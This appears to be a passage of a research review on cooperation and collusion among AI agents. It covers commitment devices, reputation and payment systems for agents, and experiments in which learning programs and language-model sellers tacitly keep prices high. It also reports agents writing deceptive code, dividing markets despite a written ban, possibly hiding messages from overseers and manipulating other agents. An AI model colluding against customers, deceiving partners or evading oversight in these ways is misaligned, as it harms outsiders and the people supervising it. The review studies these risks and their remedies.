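Other dangers come from commitments that are too rigid or rest on a mistake. The 2025 report's example is Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system often called "Dead Hand". It was meant to deter a first strike by guaranteeing nuclear retaliation even if the attack incapacitated the Soviet leadership. Hammond and colleagues describe it as automatic and largely irrevocable once triggered. A false alarm could therefore have caused a nuclear launch.

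Removing people's ability to stop a system from retaliating makes the system dangerous, but it also makes the threat believable. If a person can step in, an enemy may gamble that the person will. Hammond and colleagues warn that this gives people a reason to hand decisions about retaliation to AI agents. Several parties may also race to commit first and end up with incompatible commitments, like two drivers in a game of Chicken who both lock their steering wheels.

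They propose keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and designing agents that can renegotiate commitments when circumstances change. Both measures reduce the danger of a mistake but weaken the commitment. That matters little for a contract about traffic data, where a wrong decision does little harm and the parties can start again, but the trade-off is much harder for deterrence.

Dafoe and colleagues also asked whether multilateral commitment devices, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion more than unilateral ones do. The extortion example supports this idea, since A's threat works only because A can bind itself without B's consent. If every binding commitment needed both agents' consent, B could reject the 40% offer and propose equal terms. A might still hold out for more, but it couldn't make its refusal irreversible.

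### Tests with readable code

In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that agents able to make binding commitments were not yet widespread, and that mutual transparency had no practical applications yet. By late 2026 researchers had tried readable code, mediators and self-negotiated contracts with language models, but only in experiments. Identifiers, ratings and payments for agents were in public use.

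Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand strategies written as code. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs' descriptive names were hidden, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. These predictions are accurate enough to be useful, but an agent that misjudges about one program in eight would still take a considerable risk by relying on them.

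In the next experiment, copies of the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each match of ten rounds, each side saw the other's code and could rewrite its own. Some copies had instructions to cooperate without deceiving anyone, some to maximise their score, and some to use deception where it helped.

The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and mostly turned into variants of tit-for-tat. Cooperation in program equilibrium depends on reading code, but here much of it seems to have come from ordinary reciprocity. Readable code also didn't prevent deception. The deceptive agents wrote code designed to mislead, though they did not earn much more than their opponents.

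Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the score-maximisers always took over.

All of this involved two players with full access to each other's code. Companies have commercial and security reasons to keep their agents' code and instructions private, and the 2025 report's remark about practical applications still holds.

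### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of commitment devices for language models. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. Each model was told to maximise its own points and played against every combination of the others.

In the repeated games, another round followed with probability 0.8, and players saw what had happened in the last three rounds. In the reputation games, partners changed every round but could see each other's records. For mediators and contracts, each player proposed a design, the players voted, and the software enforced the winning design. Contracts specified payments between players that depended on their actions.

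The table shows the average result on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result if users gradually switch to the models that score best. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this for reputation.

| Mechanism | All six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
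| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected almost every time. Competition between models made this worse, because the few that cooperated lost ground. With a mechanism, competition instead drove out the models that failed to take advantage of it. Hammond and colleagues had worried that selection would favour harmful traits, but here the traits it favoured depended on whether there was a mechanism.

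In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players, although universal defection also remains an equilibrium. In practice, reputation did far worse than the theory allows. The models usually punished partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Results got worse when the models had more information about earlier partners, even though this should help players tell a justified punishment from a betrayal.

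The comparison favours contracts and mediators because the software enforced them perfectly and at no cost. The experiment shows that models use enforcement well when somebody provides it, but not who would provide it between two companies' agents.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

Wyse and colleagues studied agreements with more complicated terms. In their game, two copies of a model cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour, and on many boards a player can't reach the goal without the other's chips. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. Players can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises.

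The six models failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to keep 1% and Qwen-3-30B failed to keep 94%.

In other runs, the players could first negotiate a binding contract about who would pay for which squares. In one version, a separate model turned the contract into a short piece of code that both players had to accept. In the other, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model reread the conversation at every turn to decide whether the contract covered a move.

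On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract in code and 46% with one in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to finish. Players with a contract in ordinary language made fewer extra trades, often because they wrongly thought the contract already covered their needs. At least for these models, a vague contract can therefore be worse than none.

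On boards where only one player needed help, contracts in code raised the weaker player's score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. The stronger player could have demanded something in return but rarely managed to. An owner who wants an agent to bargain well would see this as a fault. The models date from 2025 and always played against copies of themselves, so a more skilful or ruthless opponent might have obtained quite different terms.

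### Identifiers and ratings for agents

In the 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues proposed unique identifiers for AI agents so that reputation systems could develop. One such system, the ERC-8004 standard, went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and soon afterwards on BNB Smart Chain and Base. It provides for three public registries. The first gives each agent an identifier and points to a description of its services, the second stores ratings from clients, and the third is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work.

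In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one working service. Most of the rest were placeholders. The third registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

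Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers who rated agents, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Without their reviews, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no valid rating left. The rules bar owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Building up or ruining a reputation typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

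A small extension of the delivery example shows why this matters. Suppose a company meets a new partner every day. With probability *r* the partner sees its true record and refuses to cooperate if it has ever cheated. Otherwise the partner trusts it. An honest company earns 1/(1 − δ) in total. One that always cheats earns 1.5 on the first day and 1.5(1 − *r*) on an average later day. Honesty pays if

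1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5 + 1.5(1 − *r*)δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ*r* ≥ 1/3.

If δ is 0.9, at least 37% of partners must see the true record. Fake reviews reduce this share, *r*, and it falls to almost zero if a cheating agent can start again under a new identifier.

Even an honest rating may no longer apply if the agent or its owner has changed. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a study of payment and trust systems for agents, argues that an identity should link the operator, the model or software version, the wallet the agent may use, the tasks it may perform and its past behaviour. If the owner replaces the underlying model, the old ratings are a poor guide to how the agent will now behave. ERC-8004 identifiers are also transferable, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good record along with its name.

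### Payments between agents

Agents also need a way to pay each other, for ordinary services and for the side payments in Tewolde and colleagues' contracts. Several companies have launched protocols for this. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis, lists x402 from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. It finds that x402 had by far the most traffic.

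When an agent asks for a paid resource, an x402 server replies with a price. The agent signs a permission to transfer that amount, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. An intermediary then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each. In 21% of payments, the money returned to the payer or circulated within a closed group of accounts. Another 64% moved between accounts that appeared to be linked, for example because the same source had funded them. Only 15% went to recipients with no visible link to the payer.

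Some of the linked accounts may belong to legitimate platforms that manage wallets for many customers, so this is not necessarily all fraud. Ling and colleagues therefore estimate that genuine trade was between $188,000, the amount that reached services they could identify, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be artificial. The number of payments is a particularly poor measure of adoption, because anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million for about $356,000 in transaction fees, and the intermediaries pay those fees.

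*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which tracked 21 intermediaries to Ling and colleagues' 30, found only 11.6 million payments on Base, worth $639,000. The two counts differ widely, but the market is very small by either one.

A payment protocol also solves only part of the commitment problem. It assures the seller of the money, but an x402 intermediary never returns funds, so the buyer still has to trust the seller to deliver. Very small payments help by turning one risky purchase into a repeated game. A buyer who pays a tenth of a cent per request loses almost nothing to a dishonest seller and can go elsewhere. For a large purchase that can't be split up, the buyer needs other protection, such as a working reputation system or a court.

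### Who is bound by an agent's contract

Courts can already enforce some agreements that software makes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

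In both cases the obligation falls on the company or person behind the software. This suits the delivery companies. If their agents sign a contract with a penalty of more than 0.5 for withholding data, the owners will have to pay whenever their agents withhold it, so agents that serve their owners will send the data. It works less well when several agents contribute to a loss and no single owner is clearly at fault. Hammond and colleagues list liability rules for harm from AI agents as an open research direction, and cite legal writing on the subject going back to 1992.

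Legal enforcement also depends on knowing who the owner is. If an identifier leads only to a cryptocurrency wallet, the other party doesn't know whom to sue. A registry that recorded the operator, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends, would let agents that have never met rely on ordinary contract law. But it would also make anonymous trading harder and raise the privacy concerns that Hammond and colleagues associate with monitoring agents.

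## Collusion, or cooperation that harms outsiders

Repeated dealings, binding contracts and readable code help two delivery companies trust each other, including when they agree to overcharge their customers. These devices make an agreement easier to keep, whether or not it is good for anyone else.

### The same game with customers added

Suppose each company can charge €5 or €7 to deliver a parcel, and each delivery costs the company €4. Of eight customers, four would pay up to €10 and four up to €6. Everyone goes to the cheaper company, and if the prices are equal, each company gets half the customers. In the table, the customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

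| Prices | First company's profit | Second company's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge €7 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| First €7, second €5 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| First €5, second €7 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 32 |
| Both charge €5 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 32 |

For the companies this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperating" means charging €7. If both cooperate, they solve their problem and raise their joint profit from 8 to 12. But customers lose 12, and the total falls by 8 because four people go without a delivery they value at more than it costs to provide. If the companies meet every day, they can keep the price at €7 as long as each values tomorrow's profit at least half as much as today's.

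The Pareto frontier can't be used to identify the harm to customers. Even when customers are counted, no other row in the table is better for everyone than the one where both companies charge €7, because any price cut hurts at least one company. Somebody has to decide whether the companies should be cooperating at all, which is why the 2025 report needs a separate category for collusion.

### Testing the 2020 hypothesis

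In the 2020 agenda, Dafoe and colleagues give examples of cooperation that harms outsiders. Criminals deal with each other through cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems, journal reviewers ask authors for money, and a more united country may threaten its rivals. Competition is often worth protecting because it rewards effort, reveals private information and directs resources where they are most useful.

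The agenda treats coercion, the use of threats or force to get something, as a distinct danger. Coercion is hard to separate from cooperation. Knowing what another agent fears helps with both, and a legal contract supports cooperation because each side accepts punishment if it breaks the deal.

Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off. The delivery example helps test their three arguments.

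One is that the gains to participants will often outweigh the harm to outsiders. Here the companies gain 4 and the customers lose 12, so the harm is three times the gain. But the hypothesis is about broad gains in the ability to cooperate, so the customers should get better at it too. If all eight could act together, the customers could offer the companies 6 in total to charge €5. The companies would then earn 14 instead of 12, and the customers would keep 18 instead of 12. Broad cooperation repairs the damage, though the customers pay for a price that competition would have given them for nothing. Two sellers can also organise much more easily than thousands of customers, each of whom would rather let the others pay.

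Dafoe and colleagues also argue that gains in coercive skill cancel out when everyone makes them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They concede that the cancelling works best for coercion that only moves wealth around. For destructive capabilities they rely on deterrence, and point out that destruction has not increased since the invention of nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence, because a 0.5% risk of nuclear war each year would still leave about a 70% chance of seventy years without one. A further difficulty is that when sellers collude, their gains in cooperative skill do add up, but at their customers' expense.

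The historical argument is that large cooperative structures, such as states, have done better than small rival ones. But Dafoe and colleagues also observe that productive societies forbid price-fixing and bribery. The success of these societies therefore supports cooperation within rules more than cooperation in general.

Dafoe and colleagues suggested looking for capabilities that help with cooperation more than with coercion. Their example is non-binding talk, since a listener can always ignore it. This test would miss collusion, because such talk can help a cartel harm customers who are not part of the conversation.

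### What changed in the 2025 report

Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Older definitions usually require secrecy, and most classic cases break a law or a rule. These conditions fit AI poorly because even a basic trading program has no clear intentions, and existing law may not cover what it does. The usual distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they don't, may not hold if agents communicate in ways that humans don't. Models may also hide messages from the people or systems that oversee them.

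Collusion is one of the three main failures in the 2025 report, so a developer can't assume that a more cooperative agent is safer. This is consistent with the 2020 hypothesis, which allows for harm when only a few parties become better at cooperating. The later market experiments described below don't settle the matter, because only one side of the market gains new abilities. The sellers are learning programs or language models, while the customers are a formula that turns prices into sales.

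### How programs learn to keep prices high

Sellers can collude without exchanging a word. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs set prices against each other. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. It kept a score for every price in each of the 225 possible situations, 3,375 scores in all. After each period it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

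new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95, is the weight it gives to the future. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest score.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under normal competition and 100% is the profit if a monopolist controlled every seller. Profits reached 85% with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four.

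High profits alone don't prove collusion, since badly trained programs might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to the old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut left the first program worse off in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory and so could not retaliate, most of the extra profit disappeared.

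The programs reach high prices without an agreement or any notion of one. A price cut raises a program's profit for one period, then lowers it for several more because the other program has learned to respond. Cutting the price therefore ends up with a lower score than leaving it alone.

The main practical objection is that the programs learn slowly. At a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day or about 20 months at one a minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. Economists also disagree about how general the result is. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews studies in which similar prices arose because the programs had experimented too little. Another study found that prices can end up competitive if a program also learns from what it would have earned at other prices.

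### Petrol stations in Germany

Real markets are harder to study because companies rarely say how they set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for "structural breaks", dates on which a station's pricing pattern changed abruptly. For example, a station that changed its price a few times a day might suddenly start changing it far more often. Most of the breaks fell around 2017.

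Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software in response to changes in its local market. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A decision at headquarters affects many stations and is less likely to depend on conditions around any one of them.

Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted the software. Hammond and colleagues quote increases of 28% in two-station markets and 9% in all markets with competition, both from the 2020 version of the study. These are increases in the margin above the wholesale price, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage.

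If the software had only helped stations judge demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well, so the pattern points to weaker competition. Hammond and colleagues go further, saying it strongly suggests the algorithms learned to collude. But margins can't show whether the programs punished price cuts the way the laboratory programs did, and the method may have misidentified some adopters.

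### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need the long training period. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used almost the same market as Calvano and colleagues, but had a separate GPT-4 agent run each of the two firms for 300 periods. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, and could leave notes for themselves. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

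Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second noted that a lower price usually sells more. In this market the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Agents given the second version charged 1.69 on average, while those given the first charged considerably more and earned close to the monopoly profit. A seller could easily choose the more harmful version without realizing it. Asking the model wouldn't reveal much, since ChatGPT's reply to the researchers was that it would not help a user collude.

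To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes. Notes about avoiding a price war led to higher prices, and notes about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038 on average. That reduction is small compared with the gap between actual and competitive prices. Concern about price wars is probably only part of the explanation, because the agents mentioned them in just 239 of about 88,000 sentences.

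Telling the agents that early profit is better than late profit left the average price almost unchanged, at 1.685 compared with 1.689. This goes against standard theory, which predicts that impatient sellers collude less.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79. Profits were lower than GPT-4's but still about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

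### Markets with different models

Competing sellers may well use different models. Lee tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. A seller in this market has a strong reason to undercut the others. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period, but one that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34.

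When all four sellers used the same model, Claude reached 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. The GPT sellers gained nothing, but customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level, where so many customers stay away that the sellers lose money too. The GPT sellers failed to find a profitable price and showed no sign of successful collusion.

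Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Only the market with one seller per model colluded significantly less than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini sellers opened with the highest price. Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged a few cents less than Gemini sellers and earned more, while GPT sellers earned the least. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers responded to a new price cut only about one time in five.

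This differs from the retaliation that Calvano and colleagues observed. Gemini's rivals could take its customers at little risk, so its owner would have good reason to switch to another model. High prices that depend on such a patient seller may not last, but prices backed by retaliation can survive even when every owner chooses the model that serves it best.

### A written ban and enforced fines

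The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. An experiment in *Institutional AI* compared this with penalties for collusion. Two firms run by language models each chose how much of two products to make, a set-up known as Cournot competition. The firms could divide the market without talking if each concentrated on one product and largely left the other to its rival.

The experiment included 90 runs without rules, 90 with a written ban in the agents' instructions, and 90 in which a program enforced public rules. The program checked for signs of market division and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and in rare cases a temporary suspension.

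| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more when the ban was in place. Penalties work even on an agent that cares only about profit, if the chance of detection times the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the delivery illustration, each company gains 2 a day by keeping the price at €7. If an inspector catches the collusion on a quarter of days, a fine of 8 cancels the gain.

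The fall from 50% to 5.6% probably overstates what enforcement would achieve elsewhere. The program that imposed the fines measured market concentration and specialisation, and the researchers judged success by the same two measures. Agents that learned to avoid the measured pattern would appear to have stopped colluding even if they had found another way to do it.

Market division also doesn't necessarily harm customers. In an earlier experiment that this one builds on, the price of each product was 100 minus half the total output, and each unit cost one firm 40 to make and the other 50. Under normal competition, the firms would make about 47 and 27 units of a product, for a price of about 63. The agents often settled on roughly 80 and 5 units instead. That looks like severe collusion by these measures, but it gives a price of 57.5, so customers would have paid less.

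### What cartel enforcement offers

Competition authorities have long experience with human cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the authorities' methods into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents.

| Method | Example from human markets | Version for AI agents | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Reduce an agent's reward, restrict its tools or exclude it | The owner can relaunch a slightly altered agent |
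| Leniency | The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing that cartel | Protect the first agent that reports collusion | Agents may file false reports, or take turns colluding and reporting |
| Monitoring | Regulators screen electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Record messages and actions, and carry out random audits | Agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating |
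| Market design | Shipping lines agreed to stop announcing non-binding future prices | Use sealed bids, delay information about rivals and bring in new agents | Useful cooperation becomes harder too |
| Governance | Independent observers attend meetings about construction contracts | Separate overseers from operators and deploy agents in stages | People can't review millions of interactions |

Leniency is one of the methods that may transfer badly. A manager in a cartel knows about the cartel and can confess, but a Q-learning program has only a table of scores, and nothing in it corresponds to knowing that it is colluding. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal that avoids this problem. An authority guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate, which makes the cut profitable without requiring a confession. In theory the authority never has to pay, since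 all the sellers would rush to cut first.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend using models from different developers, and cite a study in which this reduced collusion. Lee found no general effect of this kind, and in *Institutional AI*, pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model. Mixing models may reduce collusion in some markets, but a regulator can't rely on it.

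Some of the methods undermine each other, or undermine cooperation that people want. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form lasting partnerships. But sanctions and the reputation systems that help honest agents trust each other only work if agents keep the same identity. A marketplace could try to avoid this problem by hiding identities from competing sellers but not from the regulator.

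### Who is responsible for the price

Competition law generally looks for an agreement between competitors. Recent American measures mostly deal with people who coordinate through shared software or data. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would limit the company's use of recent private data from competing landlords. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. New York passed a law in October 2025 against software that coordinates rents between landlords.

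These measures would not clearly cover the sellers in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, whose agents saw only their rivals' prices and made no agreement. The owners could all have acted in good faith. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, a senior Justice Department antitrust official took a stricter view, arguing that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company needs somebody who understands how its pricing technology works. This makes it harder for an owner to plead ignorance, but it doesn't settle whether high prices without an agreement are illegal.

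Even if they were, it would be hard to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini led the others to a high price but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that followed. A law against raising the price first would penalise Gemini's owner and let its rivals keep their larger profits.

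## Risks that arise in large populations of agents

Nobody can follow every move among thousands of agents, as an economist can in a market with four sellers. Dafoe and colleagues drew a useful comparison with statistical physics in 2020. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules, and a planner can likewise look for small changes that would steer a whole population.

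The comparison takes up one sentence of the 2020 agenda, but five of the seven risk factors in the 2025 report depend on the same idea. These are network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency and multi-agent security. Hammond and colleagues argue that an agent can work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm in a network. They add that developers test AI systems in isolation. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 safety tests for agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, and argue that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or information leaks between agents.

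### Errors that grow as they travel

Hammond and colleagues tested how much factual information news articles lose when a language model rewrites them repeatedly, much as a whispered message changes in the children's game of "telephone". They took 100 BuzzFeed articles and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote each article over and over in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, another copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. About 96% were correct at the start, and fewer than 60% after the eighth rewrite.

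If each rewrite preserves a fraction *s* of the correct answers, then 0.96 × *s*⁸ = 0.60, so *s* = (0.60/0.96)^(1/8), or about 0.94. Each rewrite therefore removes roughly 6% of the remaining accuracy. A developer who tested a single rewrite would see accuracy fall from 96% to about 90.5%, which may look acceptable for a humorous version of an article.

The experiment probably overestimates how much false information such a chain would produce. An article for teenagers may leave out details on purpose, but a question about an omitted detail counts as wrong, just like one about an invented detail. The experiment also had no human editors for comparison, and both models are long out of date.

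Later experiments found similar effects, though the loss was not always steady. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested chains of translations, found that longer chains degraded the text more and that adding languages or models often made the distortion worse. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tracked how certain text sounded as models repeatedly rewrote their own output. The distortion levelled off in some cases and kept building up in others, so a developer can't predict how a long chain will behave from the result of one step.

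One agent's error can also spread to many others. Suppose an agent sends a false report to ten others, and each has a 9% chance of accepting it and passing it on to ten more. Each misled agent then misleads 0.9 others on average, so the error dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents, including the first. At 11%, each misled agent misleads 1.1 others on average, and the error can spread through the whole network. A developer testing a single agent would need thousands of trials to tell 9% from 11%.

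Hammond and colleagues call this kind of sudden change, in which a small difference in the parts transforms the behaviour of the whole, a "phase transition". Real agents may be well past the threshold, since Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another's factual claim against its source.

The connections in a network can change too. Agents may come to deal mostly with other agents because those agents reply faster or cost less than people. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum where bots meant to improve the discussion ended up talking to each other and sidelining the people.

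### Why copies of one model fail together

Suppose five agents check a contract, and each misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five miss the error is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the probability is 1 in 10, the same as for one agent. Testing a single agent would show a 10% miss rate in both cases.

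Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to share a few underlying models, because only wealthy companies can afford to build the best ones. The models' training data also overlap. Each agent's owner may be sensible to choose the best model available. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

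Real agents fall somewhere between full independence and identical mistakes. If *N* agents make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. The formula comes from statistics, where it describes how much an average improves when the measurements are not independent. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so adding agents soon stops helping.

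| Correlation of errors | Ten agents are worth | A thousand agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation using copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The copies bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent. Markets of 5 to 40 agents did about equally well. The errors of models from different families were less correlated, at 0.40.

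Much of the similarity came from the stage of training that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. In a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so a developer testing one copy would have seen only an improvement. The study used small and medium-sized models and questions based on common misconceptions, which may have made the models' errors more alike than usual.

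Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies.

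Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of these rejections are justified, since the firms shared one job description and every firm should reject a poor match. But if the models all underrate a good applicant in the same way, no firm will interview that person.

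High correlation doesn't prove that models share a flaw. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. This may partly explain the result of *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training. Whatever the cause, agents that are supposed to check each other still fail at the same time. The remedy does depend on the cause, because mixing models can remove errors that come from shared training but not those that come from hard questions.

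### What competition rewards

Training shapes an agent before release. After release, developers and users shape the population by keeping some agents and dropping others. Suppose 1% of shopping agents deceive sellers, and the ratio of deceptive to honest agents rises 20% each month. After about 25 months, half of all agents are deceptive, although no single agent has changed. A regulator who tested one randomly chosen agent at the start would have had a 99% chance of picking an honest one.

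Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting agents by rank can reward them for harming rivals. An agent that gives up 1 to make its rival lose 2 is worse off but moves ahead in the ranking. Competition can also produce unexpected skills. In one earlier experiment, simple agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools and coordinate. In another, an agent learned to manipulate others over a shared communication channel. Agents may also pick up harmful tendencies from human text, such as the belief that one side of a negotiation can gain only if the other loses.

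Most of this evidence comes from simple agents in games. For language models, the 2025 report relies on Vallinder and Hughes's Donor Game experiment, where the outcome depended on which model the agents used. Tewolde and colleagues later found that selection favoured cooperation once somebody enforced agreements, so competition doesn't always make agents less cooperative.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, shows more concretely what competition among agents might reward. Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote the 2021 *Nature* commentary on cooperative AI, advised the project. The simulation had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, each with its own agent. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about menus and prices, received offers and paid. The customer gained only if the order met every requirement,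 and the gain was the value of the meal, which the researchers set at twice the average price, minus the price paid.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when they were shown more businesses. With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

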